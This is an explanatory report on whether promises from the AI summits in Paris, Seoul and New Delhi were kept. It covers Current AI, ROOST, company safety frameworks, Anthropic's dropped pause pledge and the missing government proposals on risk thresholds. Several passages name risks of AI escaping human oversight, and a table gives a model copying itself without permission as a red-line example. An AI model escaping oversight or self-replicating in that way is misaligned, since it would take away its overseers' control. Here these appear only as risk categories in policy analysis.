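Current AI launched on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit, to fund AI tools for people whom companies have little commercial reason to serve, because they speak languages with few speakers or cannot pay. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and wants advice, but speaks no English. Current AI appears to be the platform and incubator for public-interest AI that governments announced in their closing statement.

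Martin Tisné founded Current AI and chairs its board, according to the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques. He also runs AI Collaborative, one of Current AI's main funders and part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists the other core partners as the French government, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Tisné's two jobs give one funder a direct say in how the others' money is spent.

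Eight more governments pledged support: Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The launch announcement gives no sums for them.

Sources disagree about Current AI's legal form. The French think tank calls it an association, and Current AI calls itself a partnership. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) described it as a foundation with an initial endowment of $400 million. An endowment is money an organization already owns, but by July 2026 The Next Web was describing the $400 million as commitments, which funders can pay over several years or not at all. It is unclear how much Current AI has received.

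Current AI aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years, although a Swiss university involved in one of its projects writes that Current AI "is mobilizing" this sum. Current AI claimed more than $400 million in July 2025, and the published total was much the same a year later, so it had about a sixth of its target after more than a quarter of the time. The French government promised €100 million, about a quarter of that total.

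Current AI was also slow to start spending. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and began looking for its first chief executive that July (Current AI, 2025). The job went to Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In June 2026, sixteen months after the launch, Current AI awarded its first grants to four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The grants totaled $3.2 million, less than 1 percent of the money committed.

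The grants pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and tools for auditing AI systems. Bdeir rejects the idea that the amount is too small to matter, saying, "Scale is not always the measure." That argument is reasonable for the language projects, since a modest grant can fund recordings that no company would make. It is less convincing for Current AI's larger ambition, a complete set of open technology from chips to apps, because the companies it would compete with spend billions.

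Data ownership is a harder problem, and Bdeir admits that none of the four grantees has fully solved it. She criticizes companies for building multilingual models without consent, and says that missionary translations of the Bible have become training data for some Indigenous languages before the communities agreed. Current AI wants communities to build the tools themselves and keep the data nearby.

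Current AI also builds products with partners. In India it worked with Bhashini, the government's language technology unit, on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. The design is open source, so others can copy it. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* summarizes a session at which the partners demonstrated a prototype and Bdeir traced her organization back to the Paris summit.

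In July 2026 Current AI launched a chatbot, Alpha Chat, in Geneva. Ten organizations built it in seven weeks, each supplying a part, such as a model, computing power or safety tools. It runs on Apertus, an open language model from Swiss public institutions, according to *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, published by EPFL, one of the universities that developed the model. Alpha Chat is designed not to pose as a person or keep people talking. Users can see which tools it is using and how much energy they have used, and can delete all their data with one click. EPFL calls it an experimental prototype, the first result of a 12-month project to build an easy-to-use product entirely from open parts.

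Current AI's choice of Apertus, a Swiss model, is some evidence that it is independent of the French government. President Macron had said at the launch that Current AI would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe", and the head of the French company Mistral AI was among its public supporters. Current AI chose Apertus after comparing the available models for openness, governance, data origin and range of languages. The French government remains a major funder, and it is unclear whether it has a seat on the board.

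Current AI has drifted slightly from its launch plans. Fortune described an organization that would make grants, and the launch announcement's aims included healthcare and ways to measure AI's social and environmental impact. Most of its known work so far concerns language, and its most visible product is a chatbot. This work still fits the broad purpose the governments set in Paris, to support public-interest projects and connect existing ones. The verdict is *kept*, though on a small scale compared with the sums announced.

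### ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) develops free moderation tools whose code anyone can inspect and adapt. Any service that lets people post messages or pictures has to find abuse, decide what to do about it and act quickly. Large companies have built their own systems for this, but smaller ones often have to buy them or go without.

ROOST launched at the Paris summit with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*. ROOST put the figure at $28 million in its launch letter. Platformer welcomed the project because large platforms had been cutting back on safety work. Meta, for example, had stopped using some automated systems that identified harassment and misinformation.

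François announced the first board of ROOST, a nonprofit, in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*. With a board, ROOST can make decisions without depending on any summit host. No government is among the funders named at ROOST's launch.

ROOST's two main products are Osprey and Coop. Osprey is a rules engine that checks activity on a service against rules written by the safety team. A rule might, for instance, stop any new account that sends the same link to hundreds of strangers within a minute. Coop is a review console where staff look at suspicious material and decide what to do with it. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. Discord, which also funds ROOST, therefore has a practical reason to keep the project going.

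ROOST used money from philanthropic donors to buy the technology of a startup called Cove, and a law firm worked on the deal for free. This was probably quicker than writing new software, and it made a private company's tools publicly available.

At the end of its first year, ROOST (2025) prioritized getting more services to adopt Osprey and turning Coop into a complete moderation system. It released Coop 1.0 on 9 June 2026. ROOST says in *Coop 1.0* that it has fixed faults, strengthened security and made the software ready for everyday use. Anyone can download it, and a public working group meets every two weeks. ROOST advertises it as the world's first free, open-source child safety infrastructure for every platform, but a release does not show how many services use Coop or how many children it protects.

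ROOST's work has moved closer to AI. A week before the release, it announced a partnership with Mila, the Montreal institute that helps produce the International AI Safety Report, to develop open-source guardrails for AI, starting with the safety of young people. ROOST also took part in the OECD's call for tools in New Delhi. No summit text required ROOST to do either, and it chose to because they suited its work.

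ROOST's founders *kept* their promise. Governments deserve little of the credit, because they gave the founders a place to launch ROOST in Paris but did not promise to build the tools. The French organizers did help by hosting a summit attended by technology executives, which was a good place to bring companies and donors together.

### The coalition for sustainable AI

The Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI depends more on the French government than Current AI or ROOST does. France still coordinates it with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the ITU, and it has no known endowment. The coalition describes itself as a global community of stakeholders, and companies, associations and research institutions can join.

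UNEP (2025) counted more than 100 partners at the launch, including eleven countries. The French ecology ministry counted slightly fewer in its version of the same announcement, probably because some partners joined between the two versions.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Members & Supporters* now lists fourteen governments as supporters. They include every government that has hosted a summit so far (Britain, South Korea, France and India), even though Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list.

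The Coalition for Sustainable AI itself has mostly done networking and publicity. In 2025 it set up a directory of members and began sending them notices of funding and events. It also attended seven large conferences, including the UN climate talks in November. Its presentation for new members, *2026 New comers*, sets the goal of making the directory and notices more used and more useful in 2026, which suggests that members were not using them much.

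A more substantial result is a paper on measuring AI's environmental impact, which ITU (2026) published in updated form for the New Delhi summit. Two companies can report very different energy use for similar systems if one counts only the electricity that runs the model and the other also counts training and chip manufacturing. The paper warns against conflicting methods and argues for a common international approach. It is the clearest case of a Paris project bringing unfinished work to the next summit. UNEP and the ITU were able to help because they had staff in place throughout.

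The coalition has also organized a side event for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and asked for ideas for new workstreams. Its website promotes a startup competition for AI tools that help coastal areas adapt to climate change, run by a unit of the French ecology ministry, with finals in Biarritz in June 2026. The competition is useful to French coastal policy but has less to do with making AI itself cleaner.

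France promised to bring companies and others together on AI's environmental impact, and the coalition's later activity shows that it has done so. This changes the coalition's status from *unclear*, which was based on the launch figures alone, to *kept*. The verdict does not mean that any company has reduced its energy use as a result. The coalition did not promise a reduction, and more events would not be evidence of one.

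### What France had wanted

Before the Paris summit, France's national AI commission proposed a €500 million fund and a world AI organization. Current AI, the closest result to the fund, has commitments of a little over $400 million, less than the commission proposed. The French government's share is only a fifth of the €500 million. Philanthropies and technology companies committed much of the rest of Current AI's money.

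The summit did not create the world AI organization. Governments would have had to agree on its membership, budget and powers, whereas a fund can start once a few donors agree. To cover the leading developers, the organization would have needed both China and the United States to join, and the United States would not even sign the Paris declaration. France chose projects that willing partners could start without the others' consent.

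This limits what Current AI and the coalition can do. Current AI can pay for an audit tool but has no authority to audit a company that refuses, and the coalition cannot require anyone to adopt a method it recommends for measuring energy use. Both usefully supplement the work of governments, but neither replaces the international body that the commission proposed.

### "We take note"

The New Delhi Declaration committed governments to even less. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, they "take note" of seven of the nine products, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that something exists without approving it or promising to support it. They "recognize" the other two, the Trusted AI Commons and a set of principles on resilient and efficient AI. Their strongest wording was for the principles, which they said "would guide us" towards such systems.

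The governments used the word "voluntary" ten times. They wrote that the charter should operate "while respecting national laws" and described one of the playbooks as a "knowledge output". They named no ministry, international organization or company to run any of the platforms, and set no budget or deadline.

The cautious wording helped India gather an unusual group of endorsers, including Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. Few of these governments would have agreed to give a shared office authority or to fund it. India got broad support for its topics, but the endorsers had no obligation to help.

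India published more documents than the governments had noted in their declaration. On its website, IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI program, lists papers on child safety, climate and "human flourishing" in *Key Outcomes*, but the declaration mentions none of them. *Key Outcomes* also includes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are promises made by companies. The Swiss organizers have promised to build on the outcomes of earlier summits, so they would first have to decide whether to count everything India published or only what the declaration's 92 endorsers agreed to.

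### Who is to run the New Delhi platforms?

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework, so unlike a website or a grant program, it does not need an office. It aims to widen access to the basic resources for AI (which would include computing power and data), support innovation that suits local needs, and strengthen the local AI industry. A government could follow the charter by, for example, letting universities in poorer countries use a public supercomputer. But the charter is voluntary, and no government promised in the declaration to share anything specific. If a supercomputer did open to foreign users, it would be hard to know whether the charter had influenced the decision.

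The Global AI Impact Commons, which is meant to help countries copy and expand successful uses of AI, needs more upkeep. A health ministry that wanted to copy a program for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays would need to know how many cases the program missed, what it cost, which equipment it ran on and whom to ask for help. Someone has to collect and check those details. The declaration describes the Commons in the present tense as a practical platform, but does not give anyone this job. The number of entries would be a poor measure of whether the Commons works, because success stories could stay online for years without helping a single ministry.

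The International Network of AI for Science Institutions has the best prospects of the four in theory. It is meant to connect scientific communities and pool their research capacity, and scientific institutions already have staff, equipment and reasons to work together. A laboratory with good data but few computers could gain a great deal from a partner with many computers but little good data. The network of AI safety institutes has lasted for similar reasons, but it started with ten known members and a chair, and its members began with a shared test. The endorsers in New Delhi referred only to "participating institutions" without listing them.

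The platform for social empowerment was the least developed. The governments noted "the development of" a platform where countries could exchange knowledge and practices, so it was not finished when they met. They did not name it, but it may be the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which appears among IndiaAI's outcome documents, since the two cover much the same subject.

The verdict on all four is *unclear*. India has published texts for the charter and the science network, but these do not show that anyone is sharing computers or running joint research. Even after the Geneva summit, the vague wording will make it hard to say what would count as failure.

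### Foundation or ministry?

If no other organization takes on a New Delhi platform, the work falls to the Indian government. Unlike a new foundation, a ministry already has staff and offices, can obtain public data, and does not have to spend a year looking for a chief executive. Bhashini is a government unit with a defined job, and its device with Current AI is further along than anything known to have come from the four platforms. The platforms are therefore at risk because nobody has publicly been given the job of running them, rather than because the government controls them.

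The risk with a ministry is that its priorities change. A new minister may want a new project, and officials who ran a summit will move to other work. Foreign governments have little influence over this because they have no seat in the ministry and contributed no money they could withdraw. Even a well-run platform can lose foreign users if they see it as serving the host's interests.

A foundation with its own money is better protected from a change of government. If the French government stopped paying Current AI, about three quarters of its funding commitments would remain. This may soon matter, because Macron's term ends in May 2027 and his successor may not care about a project from Macron's summit. ROOST is even less exposed, since its known funders are companies and philanthropies.

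Independence also allows the drift that orchestration theory predicts. Current AI's board could decide to spend most of its money on a chatbot, and the governments that welcomed it in Paris would have no obvious way to object. Its funders have more influence than the summit does, and some sell AI products. Google, for example, helps pay for a public alternative to products like its own. Its motive may be conviction or good publicity, but Current AI would have to be careful if its work began to threaten a funder's business. So far there is no sign that this has happened.

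The sustainability coalition combines the two methods. A French ministry does part of the work, and two UN bodies, UNEP and the ITU, do the rest with their own staff. If France lost interest, the UN bodies could continue, although they would probably run fewer events in France. India could make a similar arrangement for its platforms without creating a new foundation or raising hundreds of millions of dollars. It has already obtained limited help of this kind from the OECD for the Trusted AI Commons.

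The results from Paris and New Delhi differ partly because the Indian platforms are newer. They were ten months old in December 2026. At that age, Current AI had made no grants and produced very little, but it had a founder, known funders and a public list of partners, so it was clear whom to ask about it. India has until June 2027 to give each of its platforms at least these things.

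## Did companies keep the promises they made in Seoul and New Delhi?

At the latest count, in June 2026, 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had published a safety framework, the easiest promise to check. Several of the largest have since weakened the hardest promise, which was to stop developing a model if they cannot make it safe enough. The promises companies made in New Delhi in February 2026 cover other subjects, and their only known deadline is the Geneva summit.

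### What the companies promised in Seoul

The commitments have eight clauses, and the first five are about managing risk. Companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose them and give specific examples. They would describe how they would keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behavior or by protecting its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, from theft. They also promised to decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold, and to keep improving all these methods.

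The strongest promise is in the fourth clause of the text published by the UK government, where companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

Suppose a company decides that none of its models may help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It would have to explain which test results would show that a model could give such help, because the text requires that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". If a new model reached the threshold, the company could add filters that block dangerous answers and test again. If testers kept getting past the filters and nothing else worked, the company would have to stop.

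The last three clauses deal with accountability and openness. Companies promised to follow their own rules and to give named people the responsibility and resources to apply them. They would report publicly on how they were doing, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They would share more with their home governments and explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to check their work.

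The only deadline was for each company to publish a framework on severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The signatories could change their approach later, provided they announced the changes and gave their reasons.

Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted before the summit. For those three, the promise mainly meant keeping a policy they already had. The summit may have made more difference to the other signatories, which had to write one.

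Sixteen organizations signed in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later: the American companies Magic and Nvidia, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

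### How many published a framework?

No summit host published a check on whether the companies had met the deadline. Nonprofits and researchers did the checking, and even a UN agency's report, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), pointed to a civil society tracker when it covered the commitments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that checking whether a company has released a promised document is the easiest kind of monitoring. A government could therefore have done it in a few days.

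The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

The most useful running list is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. An earlier version had ten finished frameworks and a draft from xAI, but nothing from Nvidia, which published its framework later. The table combines the two versions.

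| Result | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework by about the time of the Paris summit | 10 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft first, finished framework later | 1 | xAI |
| Framework published late | 1 | Nvidia |
| Related document only | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

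Six of the original sixteen signatories have no proper framework on METR's list, and the Midas Project also gave six companies an F. If these are the same six companies, another four had published something by February 2025 but left out part of what they had promised.

The number of published frameworks then stopped growing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight of the 20 signatories as failing to honor the commitment, including all three Chinese companies. A month later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve frameworks, and METR still reported twelve in June 2026.

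Twelve companies have *kept* the promise to publish, two of them late. The promise has *changed* for IBM, which summarized its existing AI governance, and for Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. It has *lapsed* for the other six. The text does not exempt companies that build no frontier models from publishing, although some of the eight could argue that they build none and so have no severe risks to report.

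Some companies based in past or future host countries did not keep their promise to publish a framework on time. Mistral AI, which is based in Paris, missed the deadline set for the Paris summit. In the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, G42 published a framework but the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

### How good are the frameworks?

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company finds, analyzes and reduces risks and how it organizes its decisions. The paper explains each of the 780 scores and quotes the relevant passage.

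Anthropic had the highest total score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and copying the best practices would earn 75 percent. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a position resembling an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

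These scores don't measure how much of the Seoul promise each company kept. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The companies did not promise in Seoul to meet those standards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that a written policy may differ from what a company does. A company with careful engineers but a brief framework would score badly.

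Some of their findings bear directly on the Seoul text, though. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold, although the signatories had agreed that this should be possible. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps, including a pause in development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

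The Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index gave no company better than a C+ in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and several reviewers share its concerns, so the grading is demanding. Two of the graded companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments.

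Mistral AI objected that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly, because customers can then choose their own safety controls. It also argued that a handful of companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone. These are reasonable arguments for open models, but they are weaker as an excuse for having no framework. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so assessing it before release matters more.

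It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks than what the frameworks contain. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that compliance often remained unclear, and named Anthropic and G42 as companies that had promised to commission outside reviews. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues attributed the shortage of outside assessments to the newness of most frameworks, scarce public information and the lack of standard audits. The verdict on the promise to follow the frameworks is *unclear* for most signatories.

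### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy is a good test of the fourth Seoul clause, because Anthropic had a framework before anyone else and outside assessors have ranked it first. The company published the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the company adds stronger security and stricter controls on a model's use when the model crosses a capability threshold, for example in helping to produce chemical or biological weapons.

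Under the earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The difference would matter most in a close race. If a new model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the earlier policy called for a pause until they were. Under the new one, Anthropic could continue if a rival was close behind or ahead. The fourth Seoul clause commits a company to stop if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold, with no exception for competition.

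On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic briefly explains that it updated the policy "to reflect our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". Semafor's headline gives a more informative reason, which is to avoid slowing development. The argument for such an exception is that if one careful company pauses while less careful ones carry on, it loses its influence over the technology and the dangerous capability arrives anyway. At the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic had already argued that governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, which would at least put competitors under the same duty.

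In place of the pledge, the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes the dangers of its models and explains its decisions on whether to continue developing and deploying them. The reports go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who help choose its directors. Outside reviewers can also examine them. Readers can learn more from these reports than from a threshold that no model has reached, but the reports do not limit what the company may decide.

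According to Axios, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. They called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Two months before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues had described how one company's lower standard could give the next a reason to lower its own, if each company judges its own risks against those of its competitors.

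The critics have the better case on the Seoul promise. Anthropic already had strong competitors in May 2024, when it signed a clause that made no exception for them. Its argument about pausing alone may well be right, but it supports binding every developer by law, not the claim that the original promise still stands. In Anthropic's defense, the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they announce the change and explain why, and Anthropic made its new policy public. The verdict on its promise to stop is *changed*.

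No summit host was in a position to question the change. It took effect five days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined Prime Minister Modi on stage in New Delhi to announce new commitments, and the next summit was sixteen months away.

### From promises to law

The European Union and California legislated without waiting for a summit to take up the Bletchley chair's question about a legal basis for voluntary promises. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to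 $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

Unlike the summits, these laws give an authority the power to demand a document and act if it does not arrive. They also differ from the Seoul commitments in what they require. The EU's code requires companies to send their frameworks to a regulator, so a company with none on METR's list may still have filed one there. The California law holds a company to what it has written about itself. Because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, the threat of a fine gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

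Anthropic responded in December 2025 by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other rules. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The pause pledge it removed was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it does not use for legal compliance. A regulator enforcing a company's compliance framework can require a pause only if the framework promises one.

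The Seoul summit probably helped bring about these laws, because it spread frameworks from three companies to a dozen and gave lawmakers examples to work from. A larger effect is hard to show, since the leading companies had frameworks before the summit and the EU was already regulating AI. By 2026, large American developers had more to fear from regulators in California or the EU than from awkward questions at a summit. It is less clear how much pressure the two laws put on the Chinese signatories, none of which had published a framework.

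### The New Delhi commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced two commitments and then read out four, but the third and fourth largely repeated the second.

The first promise is to publish statistics on how people use AI. Companies would draw these from anonymous, combined data and could release them directly or through international collaborations, according to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026). A developer might report what share of conversations in Kenya concern farming or computer programming without revealing who asked what. India's technology ministry, quoted by Global Government Forum, hopes this will help governments understand the effects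 on jobs, skills and productivity.

The second promise is to improve how companies test their systems in different languages and cultures, especially in developing countries. Translation alone is not enough. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. Health questions written in English and translated into Hindi might not cover what Indian patients need to know about the disease.

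*The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven signatories. Seven are international companies that had also signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four are Indian: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage, so either one company sent two representatives or the list is missing a name.

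The companies have until the next summit, in Geneva, to publish their usage statistics. No deadline for the language tests is known. The companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework, which is a poor fit because its questionnaire has no section on usage statistics.

Anthropic has the clearest record on usage data because it started early. It released its first Economic Index in the week of the Paris summit, a year before it made the New Delhi promise, and had published six by July 2026. Each analyzes millions of anonymized conversations with its model, Claude, and the company makes the underlying dataset public. For Anthropic the verdict on this promise is *kept*, although the New Delhi summit did not prompt the project. For the other signatories it is *unclear*, and they still have six months to keep the promise.

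Companies have fewer results to show for the language promise, and the verdict is *unclear* for all eleven. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced work with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI on tests suited to India. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Indian community health workers, who know which words people use for their symptoms and how long an answer they want, to create a set of tests called Samiksha. Bhatia and colleagues welcome such work but want companies to publish detailed results regularly and let independent evaluators test the models, so that the promise does not become a box-checking exercise. They cite a Microsoft Research review that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test.

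Both promises suit the companies that made them. Usage statistics attract attention from economists and ministers, and a model that works well in Hindi or Tamil can sell in a very large market. Fortune reported that India had become Anthropic's second-largest market. Orchestration theory would predict that companies keep promises like these, since they have their own reasons to do the work. Keeping a promise to halt a profitable model would go against their interests.

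Vaishnaw did not mention the Seoul commitments in his announcement, and the New Delhi promises contain no risk thresholds and no duty to stop. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

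The New Delhi promises did not cancel the Seoul commitments, which have no end date. In July 2026 Anthropic still listed the Seoul commitments among those it was working to meet. But 13 of the 20 Seoul signatories are not on the New Delhi list, including Mistral AI, Nvidia, xAI and all three Chinese companies. If the Swiss organizers ask only about the promises due in Geneva, those 13 will have nothing to report, and the other seven will have to report only on usage statistics.

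## Which government promises lapsed, and did the change of host cause it?

Only one major promise between governments has clearly lapsed. In Seoul, ministers planned to prepare proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit, and no such proposals appeared. It is *unclear* whether several other promises lapsed, often because governments had agreed only to discuss a subject or to cooperate where appropriate. The handover to France probably made the failure to produce the threshold proposals more likely. But other promises survived the same handover, and the ministers had chosen a task that even experts did not know how to do.

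### The wording of the threshold promise

A threshold is a point set in advance at which a developer or a government has to take extra precautions. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

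The ministers had already agreed on two examples of severe risk: help with chemical or biological weapons and escape from human oversight. They also listed what an assessment might consider, including a model's safeguards, its likely misuse and how many people it reaches. They had not agreed on what level of dangerous capability was too high.

To set a threshold for biological weapons, for example, governments might have chosen a trial in which untrained volunteers plan a harmless laboratory procedure, half with an AI model's help and half with only a search engine. They would then have had to decide how much better the group using the model could do before the risk counted as severe, who would run the trial, and what the developer had to do if its model crossed the threshold.

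According to the UK government, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said after the summit that Britain would continue to play the leading role, and her South Korean counterpart, Lee Jong-Ho, promised to carry the achievements forward to France. There is no public sign that either government then took charge of writing proposals.

### What the OECD did

The OECD did most of the known work on thresholds after Seoul. It opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024), and later extended the deadline to 1 October. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* mentions the Seoul promises as one of several reasons for the work, along with new rules in the EU and the United States. The OECD did not claim to act on the ministers' behalf.

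Alongside the consultation, OECD staff and outside researchers invited 379 experts to take a survey, and asked the 166 who took part how far they agreed with 98 statements (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The survey distinguished four kinds of threshold.

| Kind | Based on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | Computing power used to train a model | The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations |
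| Capability threshold | What a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate | A model that could help a novice make a weapon needs stronger filters |
| Risk threshold | How likely a harm is and how severe | US aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |
| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | A model that can copy itself without permission |

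Most participants wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They thought that neither companies nor governments should set these thresholds alone, and that companies should publicly disclose when a model crosses one. They also widely agreed that computing power alone is not enough to judge whether a model is too dangerous.

Survey respondents disagreed on much of what a government would need to know to write a proposal, including what role computing power should play, how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey never asked directly whether thresholds were suitable, so its questions may have implied that they were desirable.

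The OECD and the British AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session on thresholds for frontier AI on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened. It was an official side event at a science conference outside Paris. According to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), the chair of the summit's working group on safety helped introduce the session, and an OECD official presented the survey. The panelists came from companies, nonprofits, universities and public bodies such as the EU's AI Office, and no ministers were on the program.

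Participants discussed whether AI could borrow methods from aviation and nuclear power. Those industries can estimate how often a part will fail, whereas frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says the discussions "started this urgent process", but the governments had wanted proposals ready by then.

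Schuett and colleagues published the full survey results in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. Anyone drafting a proposal could have used them, but the paper proposes no thresholds for governments to adopt.

### What happened at the next two summits

The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only noted the voluntary commitments made there, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that an early draft had promised "clear monitoring" of progress on those commitments, though this might have covered only the companies' promises.

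Shortly before the summit, the think tank CFG was still urging governments to take "first steps" towards shared thresholds. It suggested that governments agree that thresholds were needed and start with interim ones expressed in words rather than numbers. This would have been a realistic way to fulfil part of the Seoul promise, though late, but the signatories did not adopt it.

None of the nine products that governments noted or recognized in New Delhi was about thresholds. One of the summit's seven themes was the trustworthiness of AI systems, but DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards in the declaration.

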